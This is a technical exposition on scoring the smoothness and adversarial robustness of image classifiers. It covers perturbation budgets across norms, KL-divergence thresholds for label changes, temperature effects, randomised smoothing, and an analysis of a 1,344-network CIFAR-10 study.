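Nicolae and colleagues define "empirical robustness" as the size of the perturbation an attack needed, divided by the norm of the image, ‖x‖, and averaged over the images on which the attack succeeded. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) sets a limit on the same ratio in advance and counts an attack as successful only if the ratio stays below that limit.

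The norm of an image depends on its brightness. A uniform CIFAR-10 image with every value at 0.5 has an l2 norm of 27.7, and one with every value at 0.1 has a norm of 5.5. A perturbation of length 0.5 is 1.8% of the first and 9% of the second, so a fixed limit on relative size allows much smaller changes to dark images. The norm also depends on how the pixels are coded. Recoding the first image by subtracting 0.5 from every value leaves the picture the same, but it reduces the norm to zero and makes the perturbation's relative size infinite.

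Averaging only over successful attacks can also give a lower score to the model that resists more of them. Suppose an attack is tried on 100 images. It succeeds on all of them against one model, with perturbations of 2%, and on only five against another, with perturbations of 1%. The first model gets an empirical robustness of 0.02 and the second 0.01, although the second resisted the attack on 95 images.

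Dividing the size of a perturbation by the number of pixels is meant to correct for resolution. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used this method to compare 18 ImageNet classifiers that take images of different sizes. For l2 lengths, the correction is too strong. Enlarging an image and its perturbation by replacing each pixel with a block of four quadruples the number of pixels but only doubles the l2 length. Changing every value by 0.01 gives a distortion per pixel of 0.000077 on an image 224 pixels wide and 0.000058 on one 299 pixels wide. If that change is just enough to fool both networks, the one with the larger input therefore looks a quarter less robust. Dividing the l2 length by the square root of the number of values gives the root-mean-square change, which is the same for both images.

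Dividing the l1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes, by the number of values gives exactly the mean absolute change per value. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) sets its budget as this mean, b. At b = 0.01, the total l1 length may reach about 31 on a CIFAR-10 image and about 1,505 on a 224 × 224 colour image. Because the mean does not show how the changes are distributed, the method also caps the change to each value.

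### Converting between norms

For an image with d values, the l2 length of a perturbation is at least its l-infinity length and at most √d times as large. It reaches the upper limit when every value changes by the same amount. This is where the l2 length of 1.74 for a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 comes from: it is 8/255 × √3,072. The smaller budget of 4/255 on a 224 × 224 colour image allows

4/255 × √150,528 ≈ 6.1.

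Halving the l-infinity budget has gone together with a 3.5-fold increase in the possible l2 length, purely because the image has more values.

Budgets written as fractions of 255 are easy to confuse when they use different norms. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) computes guaranteed lower bounds on robust accuracy at an l2 radius of 36/255, which it describes as common in the literature. On CIFAR-10, an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows perturbations about twelve times as long in l2 norm, even though 8/255 is less than a quarter of 36/255. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values in an image, an l2 perturbation of length 36/255 changes each value by 0.65/255, which is less than one step of an 8-bit image file.

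Miyato and colleagues' perturbation sizes on MNIST fit the conversion between l-infinity and l2 lengths. For ordinary adversarial training, they tried l-infinity budgets from 0.05 to 0.1 and l2 budgets from 1 to 3. MNIST images have 784 values, so the l-infinity budgets correspond to maximum l2 lengths of 1.4 to 2.8. For random perturbations, which have much less effect at a given length, they searched from 5 to 15.

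### Preprocessing and clipping

Many pipelines standardise pixel values before the network receives them, by subtracting a mean μ and dividing by a standard deviation σ. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, 2026), which tests classifiers that predict the gold price from chart images, defines the perturbation budget ε on the original scale from 0 to 1 and converts it to ε/σ. The attack's step size also has to be divided by σ, and the valid pixel range becomes (0 − μ)/σ to (1 − μ)/σ.

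With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, for example, a budget of 8/255 becomes 32/255 and the valid range runs from −2 to 2. Applying 8/255 to the standardised values without converting it changes the pixels by at most 2/255. For small perturbations, this mistake cuts the KL score to a sixteenth and makes the model look far smoother than it is. If the colour channels have different standard deviations, each needs its own converted budget.

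The same problem arises with unstandardised images, because some software stores pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1. An l2 budget of 0.5 on the smaller scale equals 127.5 on the larger one. At matching budgets, the KL score is the same on both scales, but KL divided by the perturbation's length differs by a factor of 255, and KL divided by its squared length differs by a factor of 65,025. In the library of Nicolae and colleagues, the user supplies the valid range and the values to subtract and divide by. The library applies this preprocessing inside the classifier, so an attack can work on the original pixels.

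Some preprocessing leaves no single factor for converting ε back to pixel units. Miyato and colleagues shrank the images in two datasets, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and NORB (photographs of small objects), and then whitened them, mixing the pixel values so that the data vary equally in all directions. They searched for the best ε between 1 and 5 on the whitened data. Whitening stretches directions in which images normally vary little, so perturbations of equal length in the whitened data can have very different lengths in pixels. These values of ε therefore cannot be compared with an ordinary l2 budget on the original images.

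Perturbed values below 0 or above 1 are usually clipped to the nearest valid value. Rauber and Bethge (2020) point out in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* that this shortens the perturbation, so the model receives a smaller change than intended. Suppose two pixel values are 0.9 and 0.5, and the perturbation adds 0.3 and 0.4, for a length of 0.5. The first value can rise by only 0.1, so clipping reduces the length to about 0.41.

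Multiplying the perturbation by a larger factor η restores the lost length, but it may also push more values past the limit. Researchers used to find η by binary search. Rauber and Bethge solve for it directly. Each value contributes η²δᵢ² to the squared length until it reaches the limit of its range, and a fixed amount after that, so the squared length is piecewise linear in η². Their algorithm sorts the values by the η at which each reaches its limit, then finds the linear segment on which the squared length equals ε². In the example, η is 1.22, which raises the first value by 0.1 and the second by 0.49 and brings the length back to 0.5.

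Clipping shortens a perturbation most when the image has many black or white pixels. On MNIST, where most values are 0, it cancels nearly all the downward changes to the background, which are about half of the changes a random perturbation makes there. With an l-infinity budget, this shortening is easy to miss because the largest change usually remains ε even when clipping has cancelled many others. A score divided by the perturbation's length should use the length after clipping.

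### From images to a model

A model's score summarises many images, and the choice of summary can affect which model looks smoothest. The table shows the worst-case divergences on four images for each of three invented models.

| Model | Divergences (nats) | Mean | Median | Maximum | Mean of reciprocals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 2.0 | 0.575 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
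| C | 0.001, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 251 |

Model B is smoothest by the mean and the maximum, and A by the median. C is smoothest by the mean of reciprocals, where a higher value means smoother, but this is entirely because of one image. The median doesn't reflect how unstable A is on one of the images, while the maximum depends on a single image and tends to rise as more images are tested.

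Yu and colleagues take the reciprocal of the divergence for each input, which gives heavy weight to inputs with almost no divergence. Their scores also differ widely between datasets. Undefended networks scored 58.3 on CIFAR-10 and about 170,000 on ImageNet, although a strong attack reduced the accuracy of both to below 5%. Within a dataset, the metric was fairly stable, deviating by less than 10% on MNIST and less than 5% on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 inputs.

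The choice of images also affects whether scores are comparable. Su and colleagues drew 1,000 ImageNet images and left out, for each model, those that it misclassified. A weak model is then tested only on images that are easy for it, and different models may be tested on different images. To check whether this affected their results, they repeated the experiment on the 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly, and the results were consistent. Computing a KL score requires no labels, so misclassified images can be included, which keeps the set the same for every model.

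### What to report

Another researcher can reproduce a smoothness score only if its report states:

- the outputs compared (probabilities or logits), any temperature applied, and for KL divergence the order of the two distributions and the base of the logarithm;
- the norm and budget, the pixel scale, the image size, and whether the budget applies before or after standardisation, with the values of μ and σ;
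- whether perturbed values were clipped, and whether the perturbation was rescaled afterwards;
- for random noise, its distribution and the number of draws; for a search, its objective, starting point, number of restarts, number of steps and step size;
- any divisor, including its norm and power;
- the dataset, the number of images, any exclusions, and how the scores were combined.

Ma uses ten steps of ε/10, so a pixel value reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. Yang and colleagues use ten steps of ε/5, which could cover twice that distance.

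A complete description might read: "The score is the mean, over all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, of the largest KL divergence found from the clean to the perturbed prediction, in nats at temperature 1. We searched for the largest divergence by running PGD on it with 20 steps of 2/255 and five random starts. We limited perturbations to an l-infinity budget of 8/255 on pixel values from 0 to 1, before standardisation, and clipped pixel values to that range at every step. We did not divide the divergence by the length of the perturbation."

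## When a low divergence rules out a changed prediction, and when it does not

The predicted label changes only when enough probability moves from the top class to another, which requires a minimum KL divergence. That minimum depends on how confident the clean prediction was, so a divergence too small to change the label on one image can be large enough to change it on another.

### The smallest divergence that changes the label

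Let p₁ be the highest clean probability and p₂ the second highest. Among perturbed distributions in which the second class is at least as probable as the first, the one with the lowest KL divergence from the clean prediction gives the two classes equal probability. KL divergence is convex in its second argument and zero when the two distributions match, so it never decreases along a straight line away from the clean prediction. Any such line to a distribution in which the second class is more probable passes through a tie first.

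To find the cheapest tie, treat the top two classes as one group with total probability s = p₁ + p₂. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the total into two parts. One is the divergence between the clean and perturbed distributions over the group and the remaining classes, and it is zero if the perturbation leaves the group's total and every other class alone. The other is s times the divergence from (p₁/s, p₂/s) to (½, ½), which no tie can avoid. The smallest divergence that can change the label is therefore

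p₁ ln(2p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)) + p₂ ln(2p₂ / (p₁ + p₂)).

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, prove the same result for classifiers that discard some of their noisy inputs. They also show that this threshold rises with p₁ and falls with p₂, so the runner-up is always the class that needs the least divergence to become the new prediction.

The threshold is 0.368 nats for a clean prediction of (0.9, 0.1) and 0.005 nats for (0.55, 0.45), which is over seventy times smaller. However confident the prediction, the threshold never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693 nats. For a very confident prediction, lowering the top probability from nearly 1 to ½ changes its logarithm by about ln 2. The other class's probability grows by a huge factor, but this has almost no effect on the divergence because each class's log change is weighted by its clean probability.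 A worst-case divergence above 0.693 nats therefore can't guarantee a stable label on any input.

The threshold depends on more than the probability margin, which is the gap between the top two probabilities. A ten-class prediction with 0.4 on the most likely class, 0.1 on the second and the rest spread over the others has a margin of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.096. The two-class prediction (0.65, 0.35) has the same margin but a threshold of 0.046.

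### Pinsker's inequality and the order of the distributions

Pinsker's inequality gives a simpler but more cautious threshold. It concerns the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities, and states that this distance is at most √(KL/2). A perturbation with total variation distance t can take at most t from the top class and add at most t to the runner-up, so it reduces the margin by at most 2t. The label is therefore safe whenever

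KL < ½ (p₁ − p₂)².

*Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (Zhang and Liang, 2019) measures the margin in this condition from the correct class, so the condition guarantees that the label is correct as well as stable. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) proves the step from total variation to labels separately and quotes a sharper form of Pinsker's inequality with an additional fourth-power term. For (0.9, 0.1), the sharper form raises the safe divergence from 0.320 to 0.331 nats. The exact limit is 0.368 nats.

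Another threshold comes from Li and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*. Their lemma gives the smallest Rényi divergence that can change the top class. Rényi divergences are a family indexed by a number α, and they approach KL divergence as α approaches 1, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note when they restate the lemma. In that limit the threshold becomes

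−ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²),

a formula that *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) also derives. It applies to KL divergence with the perturbed prediction first, the reverse of the usual order for smoothness scores.

| Clean prediction | Pinsker | Exact, clean prediction first | Exact, perturbed prediction first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.45) | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
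| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.0200 | 0.0201 | 0.0204 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.320 | 0.368 | 0.511 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.480 | 0.637 | 1.614 |
| (0.999, 0.001) | 0.498 | 0.685 | 2.761 |

The three thresholds are nearly equal for uncertain predictions and differ more for confident ones. When the perturbed prediction is the first argument of the KL divergence, the threshold has no upper limit, because half the weight falls on a class to which the clean prediction assigned almost no probability.

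A threshold derived for one order of the distributions can give a false guarantee when applied to the other. If a perturbation moves the prediction from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.45, 0.55), the label changes, but the divergence with the clean prediction first is 0.453 nats, below the 0.511 threshold for the opposite order. Pinsker's threshold is safe in either order because total variation distance is symmetric.

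### What a guarantee needs

If the true worst-case divergence at an input is below that input's threshold, no perturbation within the budget can change the predicted label. PGD and power iteration give only a lower bound on that divergence, so if they find 0.2 nats for a prediction of (0.9, 0.1), a better search might still find 0.5.

Randomised smoothing can supply the upper bound that a search cannot. Li and colleagues use Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and take each class's share of the votes as its probability in place of the softmax output. If two images differ by δ, the KL divergence between their noisy versions is ‖δ‖²/(2σ²), where ‖δ‖ is the l2 length. The data processing inequality implies that no classifier, however erratic, can turn these noisy versions into vote shares that are further apart. The top class is therefore safe for any perturbation shorter than

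σ × √(2 × threshold).

For vote shares of (0.9, 0.1), this guarantees a distance of 0.86σ with the clean prediction first in the divergence and 1.01σ with the perturbed prediction first. Choosing the best α in the lemma raises the distance to 1.03σ. Cohen and colleagues analyze the Gaussian distribution directly, without a divergence, and guarantee 1.28σ for the same votes. A guarantee based on KL divergence is valid but covers a considerably shorter distance. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues guaranteed 65.6% accuracy against perturbations of l2 length up to 36/255, with a classifier that was 80.5% accurate on clean images.

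The same approach needs more noise under an l-infinity budget, because the l2 length of the allowed change grows with the number of pixels. A budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows an l2 length of 1.74, so even a unanimous vote would need noise with a standard deviation above 1.74 to meet Pinsker's condition, which is more than the whole range of pixel values. Zhang and Liang reduce the divergence by replacing each noisy pixel with the nearest of a few cluster centres in colour space, which erases many of the attacker's small changes. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, this raised an ordinary network's accuracy under a PGD attack from 12.0% to 94.4%. With or without this replacement, the guarantee covers the noisy classifier and not the network inside it.

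### Why an average guarantees so little

A dataset average does not show which inputs are below their thresholds. Suppose two models are each tested on 100 images, and both have an average worst-case KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. The first has a divergence of 1 nat on one image and zero on the rest, so at most one label can change. The second predicts (0.55, 0.45) on every image and can be pushed to (0.48, 0.52), which changes all 100 labels at a divergence of only 0.0098 nats each.

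If something is known about the thresholds, the average worst-case divergence limits the share of inputs whose predicted label can change. The share of inputs whose worst-case divergence reaches a given value is at most the average divided by that value. If every clean prediction has a top probability of at least 0.9, every threshold is at least 0.368 nats, so a true average of 0.01 nats means that at most 2.7% of labels can change. The average doesn't show which inputs those are, and without the condition on confidence it doesn't limit their share.

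*A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* counts the inputs whose neighbours' outputs can diverge from theirs by more than a fixed amount, instead of averaging the divergence, so a few extreme values can't dominate. But one fixed threshold is too strict for confident predictions and too lax for uncertain ones. Comparing each input's divergence with its own threshold avoids this.

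The average worst-case divergence is more informative for a randomised classifier, which draws its label from the predicted probabilities. Pinot and colleagues prove that if no allowed perturbation moves such a classifier's prediction by more than a total variation distance of t, an attack can raise its error rate by at most t. Applying their argument to each image and using Pinsker's inequality limits the increase to the square root of half the average divergence. An average of 0.02 nats therefore limits the increase to 10 percentage points. This bound does not apply to an ordinary classifier, which always outputs the most probable class, so a tiny shift in probability near a tie can change its answer.

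### Large divergences that change no label

The threshold works in one direction only. Below it, the label cannot change. Above it, the label may or may not change, and no divergence is large enough to prove that it did. Moving a prediction from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.999, 0.001) gives

0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.999) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.001) ≈ 2.09 nats,

about a hundred times the threshold of 0.0201. The label is the same as before, and the model has only become surer of it.

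In a linear two-class classifier, a worst-case search would not select this move, because a logit shift of the same size towards and past the decision boundary has a larger divergence, 2.99 nats, and changes the label. Kim and colleagues found that in deep networks the search can end up moving away from the boundary. Random noise can also push predictions in either direction, so a random-noise KL score includes changes that only make the model more confident.

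With more than two classes, the divergence can also be large when the top class keeps the same probability. If a prediction of (0.6, 0.39, 0.01) for cat, dog and truck changes to (0.6, 0.01, 0.39), the divergence is 1.39 nats, twice the highest threshold any prediction can have, but the label is still "cat". The change does not affect robust accuracy, though it may matter to someone who uses all the probabilities.

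A model with a high KL score can still have very stable predicted labels. It may be uncertain on clean images and more confident on perturbed ones, or it may shift probability among classes it doesn't predict in either case.

### Changing the temperature

Dividing all logits by a positive temperature before the softmax changes how confident the predictions are, but not which class ranks first, on clean or perturbed images. Clean and robust accuracy therefore stay the same, even though the KL score can change greatly.

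A perturbation might move the difference between a two-class model's logits from 2 to −0.5. At temperature 1, the probability of the original top class falls from 0.881 to 0.378, and the divergence is about 0.55 nats. At temperature 10, it falls from 0.550 to 0.488, and the divergence is about 0.008 nats. The predicted label changes at both temperatures. The model looks about seventy times smoother at temperature 10, although its decision on every possible image is the same at both temperatures.

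The threshold also shrinks, from 0.328 to 0.005 nats, so the guarantee remains sound. At high temperatures, the divergence is approximately the squared change in the logit difference divided by eight times the squared temperature. The threshold has the same form, with the clean logit difference in place of the change. Because both shrink as the temperature rises, the divergence is informative about the label only when compared with the threshold at the same temperature.

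Low temperatures distort the score in a different way. For very small perturbations of a linear two-class model, the divergence is proportional to p(1 − p) divided by the squared temperature, where p is the top probability. Lowering the temperature shrinks the denominator, but it also pushes p toward 1, which makes p(1 − p) fall exponentially, so the divergence soon starts to fall too. The table shows the same model at different temperatures, with p(1 − p) divided by the squared temperature listed as "local sensitivity".

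| Temperature | Clean top probability | Local sensitivity | Threshold (nats) | KL when the logit difference moves from 2 to −0.5 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999999998 | 0.0000002 | 0.693 | 5.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.9997 | 0.0054 | 0.690 | 2.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.071 | 0.603 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.328 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.049 | 0.111 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.008 |

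Local sensitivity peaks at a temperature of about 0.83 and approaches zero on both sides, whereas the divergence of the full perturbation rises steadily as the temperature falls. At a low temperature, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, the divergence under weak random noise and any measurement at a very small budget can therefore be low even when the classifier is unstable. A true worst-case score still reveals the instability if the budget is large enough to cross the boundary, although a gradient-based search may fail to find the crossing.

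Multiplying the weights and biases of a network's last layer by a constant has the same effect as changing the temperature. Training choices that change confidence, such as label smoothing, have roughly the same effect. So even when nobody has set a temperature, part of the difference between two networks' raw KL scores may come from a difference in confidence.

### Being stable and being correct

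A constant classifier, which gives every image the same probabilities, has a perfect KL score but is no more accurate than guessing. For this reason, *Beyond Robustness* (2021), on verifying classifiers built from decision trees, treats stability as only one part of robustness. Pinot and colleagues likewise remark that a randomised classifier whose outputs approach the uniform distribution is very robust by their definition but completely inaccurate.

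Robust accuracy excludes such classifiers because it counts an input only if the model classifies the clean version correctly and no allowed perturbation changes the predicted label. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe the robust inputs as the intersection of the correctly classified inputs and the stable ones, and call the share of stable inputs "perturbation stability".

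A low KL score is evidence only about stability, but robust accuracy counts images that are both stable and correctly classified. If a model classifies 90% of images correctly and is stable on 70%, its robust accuracy lies between 60% and 70%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. It is 70% if every stable image is correctly classified, and 60% if all the misclassified images are stable.

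The leading CIFAR-10 model on the 2021 RobustBench leaderboard had 92.2% clean accuracy and 66.6% robust accuracy. It misclassified 7.8% of images before any attack, and the attack changed its prediction on another 25.6%. Greater smoothness could help with the second group, but it would only make the wrong predictions in the first group harder to change.

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) concludes that when accuracy is below one half, making predictions more stable reduces accuracy on perturbed inputs. This is because the paper measures accuracy after a given perturbation, which may turn wrong answers into right ones. For example, if a two-class model is 40% accurate and a perturbation flips 10% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, its accuracy becomes 36% + 6% = 42%. If nothing flips, it stays at 40%. The effect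 cannot occur under the worst-case definition, because an attacker can always leave a wrong answer alone. Under that definition, extra stability with the same clean accuracy never reduces accuracy under attack.

Perfect stability everywhere would be undesirable because the classifier would have to give every image the same label. Any two images are connected by small steps through the space of possible images, so if the label never changed within a small distance of any point, it would never change between them. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) raises this risk for methods that reward consistency alone. A useful classifier has to change its answer somewhere, preferably far from real images, so smoothness should be measured around images like those it will meet.

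### Correcting for confidence

One remedy is to set each model's temperature so that all the models have the same average top probability on clean images, then measure the KL score. This cancels any overall rescaling of the logits, including the tenfold one above. Confidence on individual images can still differ, so models with equal KL scores can carry different risks of a changed prediction. For example, a two-class model with a top probability of 0.88 on every image has the same average as one with 0.76 on half the images and almost 1 on the rest. The threshold is about 0.33 nats on every image for the first model, but about 0.14 on half the images and 0.69 on the rest for the second.

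Calibrating each model first makes the choice of temperature less arbitrary. A calibrated model is right on, for example, about 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence. The usual procedure is to choose the temperature that minimises the cross-entropy loss on held-out labelled images. This requires labels, which the KL score otherwise doesn't need, and a model that is well calibrated on clean images may not be well calibrated on perturbed ones.

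Calibration also tends to make less accurate models look smoother. A network that is often wrong needs a higher temperature, which flattens its predictions and lowers its divergence. Suppose that a perturbation moves the logit difference from 2 to −0.5 in two networks, and calibration assigns a temperature of 1 to the more accurate one and 2 to the other. Their divergences are 0.55 and 0.18 nats, so the less accurate network looks three times as smooth, even though the perturbation changes the predicted label in both. On a balanced ten-class dataset, a constant classifier that gives every class a probability of 10% is also perfectly calibrated and perfectly smooth.

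A third approach compares how far the prediction moves with how far it must move to change the label. The simplest version divides each input's worst-case divergence by its threshold, and a true ratio below 1 guarantees a stable label. In the example with temperatures 1 and 10, the ratios are 1.68 and 1.56, while the raw scores differ seventyfold. The ratio still depends on temperature, rising to about 7.2 at a temperature of 0.1. A ratio above 1 does not show that the label changes, since the move from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.999, 0.001) keeps the same label but has a ratio of over 100.

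Computing the score from logits removes its dependence on temperature. For each rival class, the score is the largest fall in the gap between the top class's logit and the rival's, divided by the gap on the clean input. In the example, the gap starts at 2 and falls by 2.5, so the score is 1.25 at every temperature. The label is at risk exactly when the score reaches 1 for some rival. But finding the largest fall for every rival is the same task as attacking the model, so a weak search again makes the model look more robust than it is. The score is now a continuous version of the stability test and no longer measures how far the whole predicted distribution moves.

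Another way to avoid depending on the scale of the outputs is to measure the margin in input space. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) notes that the Lipschitz constant is ill-defined for classifiers with discrete outputs, and replaces it with "class stability", which reflects how far inputs lie from the decision boundary. That distance doesn't change with temperature, but it is hard to compute for a deep network, and a successful attack gives only an upper bound on it.

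A large probability margin does not guarantee that the decision boundary is far away. Khilji and colleagues give a one-dimensional example of a classifier that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 and keeps only the votes in which the model is more than 90% confident. At the point −0.1, about 58% of the remaining votes go to the top class. The standard formula for noisy voting converts that share into a safe distance of 0.19, but the label changes at a distance of 0.1, because discarding uncertain votes raised the apparent confidence without moving the boundary further away. They also prove that, for any top-class share of the remaining votes between one half and one, some filtered classifier has a boundary arbitrarily close to the input.

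## A study of 1,344 trained models

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 and computed 17 measures for each, including the worst-case KL score and the local Lipschitz ratio. They then compared the resulting rankings with the networks' robustness. Networks that scored as smoother tended to resist attacks on test images better, but they also tended to have a larger gap between their robustness on training and test images.

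### How the networks were trained and scored

The networks differ in eight settings that researchers often adjust to improve robustness:

- the architecture, which is ResNet-18 or one of two larger relatives, WRN-28-10 and WRN-34-10;
- the training method, which is standard training, ordinary adversarial training, TRADES (which penalises KL divergence) or MART (a related method that also takes probability margins into account);
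- the number of PGD steps used to make each adversarial training image, 1 or 10;
- the optimiser, with or without adversarial weight perturbation, a technique that also perturbs the weights during training;
- the batch size, from 32 to 256 in four steps;
- random cropping and flipping of the training images, or none;
- extra training images, or none;
- early stopping, or a full run of 200 passes through the data.

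Standard training involves no attack, so the number of steps applies only to the other three methods. This leaves seven combinations of method and steps. With three architectures and 64 combinations of the remaining settings, the total is 3 × 7 × 64 = 1,344 models.

Kim, Park and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 8/255 in the l-infinity norm. For the KL score, they used ten PGD steps of 2/255 to search for the largest divergence from the clean prediction, and averaged the results over all the training images. They searched for the largest local Lipschitz ratio in the same way. Neither score corrects for confidence. They measured robustness as each network's accuracy against ten steps of PGD, separately on the training and test images.

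They computed the scores on training images because researchers who study generalisation usually ask how well training data alone can predict performance on new data. The scores therefore describe smoothness around the images used to train each network. This matters because robustness often fails to carry over to new images. Some networks withstood the attack on 100% of the training images, but the best of these withstood it on only 65% of the test images.

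### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how similarly two quantities rank the same items. Here, it is the number of pairs of networks in which the network with the higher KL score also has the higher robust accuracy, minus the number in which it has the lower robust accuracy, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

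The 1,344 networks form 902,496 pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of −0.45 means that KL score and robust accuracy rank the two networks in opposite orders in 72.5% of pairs and in the same order in 27.5%. Since a lower KL score means a smoother network, smoother networks tend to be more robust. Tau depends only on order, so it doesn't measure how much more robust they are.

### Robust accuracy on test images

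Across all the networks, tau between the worst-case KL score and test robust accuracy is −0.45, compared with −0.40 for the local Lipschitz ratio. If one picks two networks at random, the one with the lower KL score will be more robust nearly three times out of four.

The scores are much less useful for telling good networks apart. Kim, Park and colleagues ran linear regressions on the networks with low adversarial loss, which they defined as an average cross-entropy of at most 1.5 on attacked training images. (A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3.) R², the share of the variation in test robust accuracy that a fit explains, was 0.13 with the KL score and 0.16 with the local Lipschitz ratio. The best single measure reached 0.48. It is based on how much random noise can be added to a network's weights before its error rate on attacked images rises by 0.1.

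### The robust generalisation gap

The study's main target was the robust generalisation gap rather than test robust accuracy. This gap is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images. A large gap suggests robust overfitting, in which continued adversarial training makes a network more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones. The models' gaps ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points.

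Tau is also −0.45 between the KL score and the gap, and −0.23 between the local Lipschitz ratio and the gap. Smoother networks therefore tended to have larger gaps. This can be true alongside the seemingly contradictory result for test robust accuracy, as these three invented networks show.

| Network | Worst-case KL (nats) | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Gap (percentage points) |
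|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 40% | 36% | 4 |
| B | 0.4 | 65% | 48% | 17 |
| C | 0.1 | 95% | 53% | 42 |

From A to C the KL score falls while test robust accuracy and the gap both rise, so tau is −1 for both targets. The gap widens because robust accuracy rises by 55 points on the training images but only 17 on the test images. Choosing the network with the smallest gap would mean choosing A, the least robust of the three. An undefended network can have an even smaller gap, because if an attack succeeds on every image, robust accuracy is zero on both sets and the gap is zero. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) use a similar gap for artificially corrupted images in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, and warn that minimising it can favour a network that is less accurate on both the training and the corrupted images.

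The score correlates with the gap partly because it is computed on training images. The gap is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images. If a network's predictions on the training images are mostly correct and barely change under attack, its robust accuracy on those images must be high.

Kim, Park and colleagues conclude that the KL score cannot indicate robust generalisation, which is a fair reading of the results for the gap. But it would be wrong to infer that smoother networks are less robust on new images, since they tended to have higher test robust accuracy in the supplementary results.

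The correlation with the gap also weakens among networks that fit attacked training images about equally well. Among networks with low adversarial loss, tau is −0.31 for the KL score and 0.04 for the local Lipschitz ratio. Kim, Park and colleagues also sorted the networks into bins 0.1 wide by adversarial loss and averaged tau over the bins. The average was −0.09 for the KL score (standard deviation 0.14) and −0.11 for the local Lipschitz ratio (standard deviation 0.16), so smoothness barely predicts the gap among networks with similar adversarial loss.

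There is also a theoretical reason why a smooth model can have a large gap. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, study functions with Lipschitz constant L under squared loss and an l2 budget ρ. Suppose that the labels contain random noise with variance σ², and that the loss on the clean training data is R. The worst-case loss on new data then exceeds the worst-case loss on the training data by at least

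σ² − (√R + Lρ)².

With σ² = 0.09, R = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, this minimum is 0.05 for L = 1 and 0.0675 for the smoother case L = 0.5. A smooth function that has memorised noisy labels has a low loss all around each training point, but no function can average a loss below the noise level on new data. Because the formula gives only a minimum, a steeper function may still have a larger gap. The formula is informative only if the training loss has fallen below the noise level.

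### Simpson's paradox and the choice of groups

A single tau for the whole pool compares networks that may differ in all eight settings. This can mislead because of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two small networks have KL scores of 0.2 and 0.4 and gaps of 12 and 10 points, while two large ones have KL scores of 0.6 and 0.8 and gaps of 32 and 30. Among networks of the same size, the smoother one has the larger gap, so tau is −1. In all four pairs of a small and a large network, the smoother one has the smaller gap, so tau for the whole set is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33.

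Kim, Park and colleagues therefore grouped the networks in two ways. The first method, adopted from earlier work on standard training, changes one setting and keeps all the others the same. They computed tau within each of the resulting small groups and averaged the values. The second method, their own, keeps one setting the same and varies the rest, which produces a few large groups. In the example with four networks, changing only the size gives a tau of 1, while keeping the size the same gives −1.

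The product of the layers' Frobenius norms, a measure based on the size of the weights, correlated more strongly with the gap among networks with the same architecture. Its tau averaged 0.37 within these groups, compared with 0.18 across the whole pool. The product's logarithm runs from about 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and from about 140 to 200 for WRN-28-10, so comparisons across architectures mostly reflect which architecture a network has.

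The table gives the averages and standard deviations for the worst-case KL score.

| Setting | Robust accuracy, only this setting varies | Gap, only this setting varies | Robust accuracy, this setting kept the same | Gap, this setting kept the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | −0.55 ± 0.49 | −0.42 ± 0.53 | −0.44 ± 0.01 | −0.45 ± 0.01 |
| Training method | −0.57 ± 0.36 | −0.36 ± 0.36 | −0.47 ± 0.15 | −0.35 ± 0.29 |
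| Attack steps in training | −0.94 ± 0.35 | −0.71 ± 0.71 | −0.29 ± 0.36 | −0.15 ± 0.19 |
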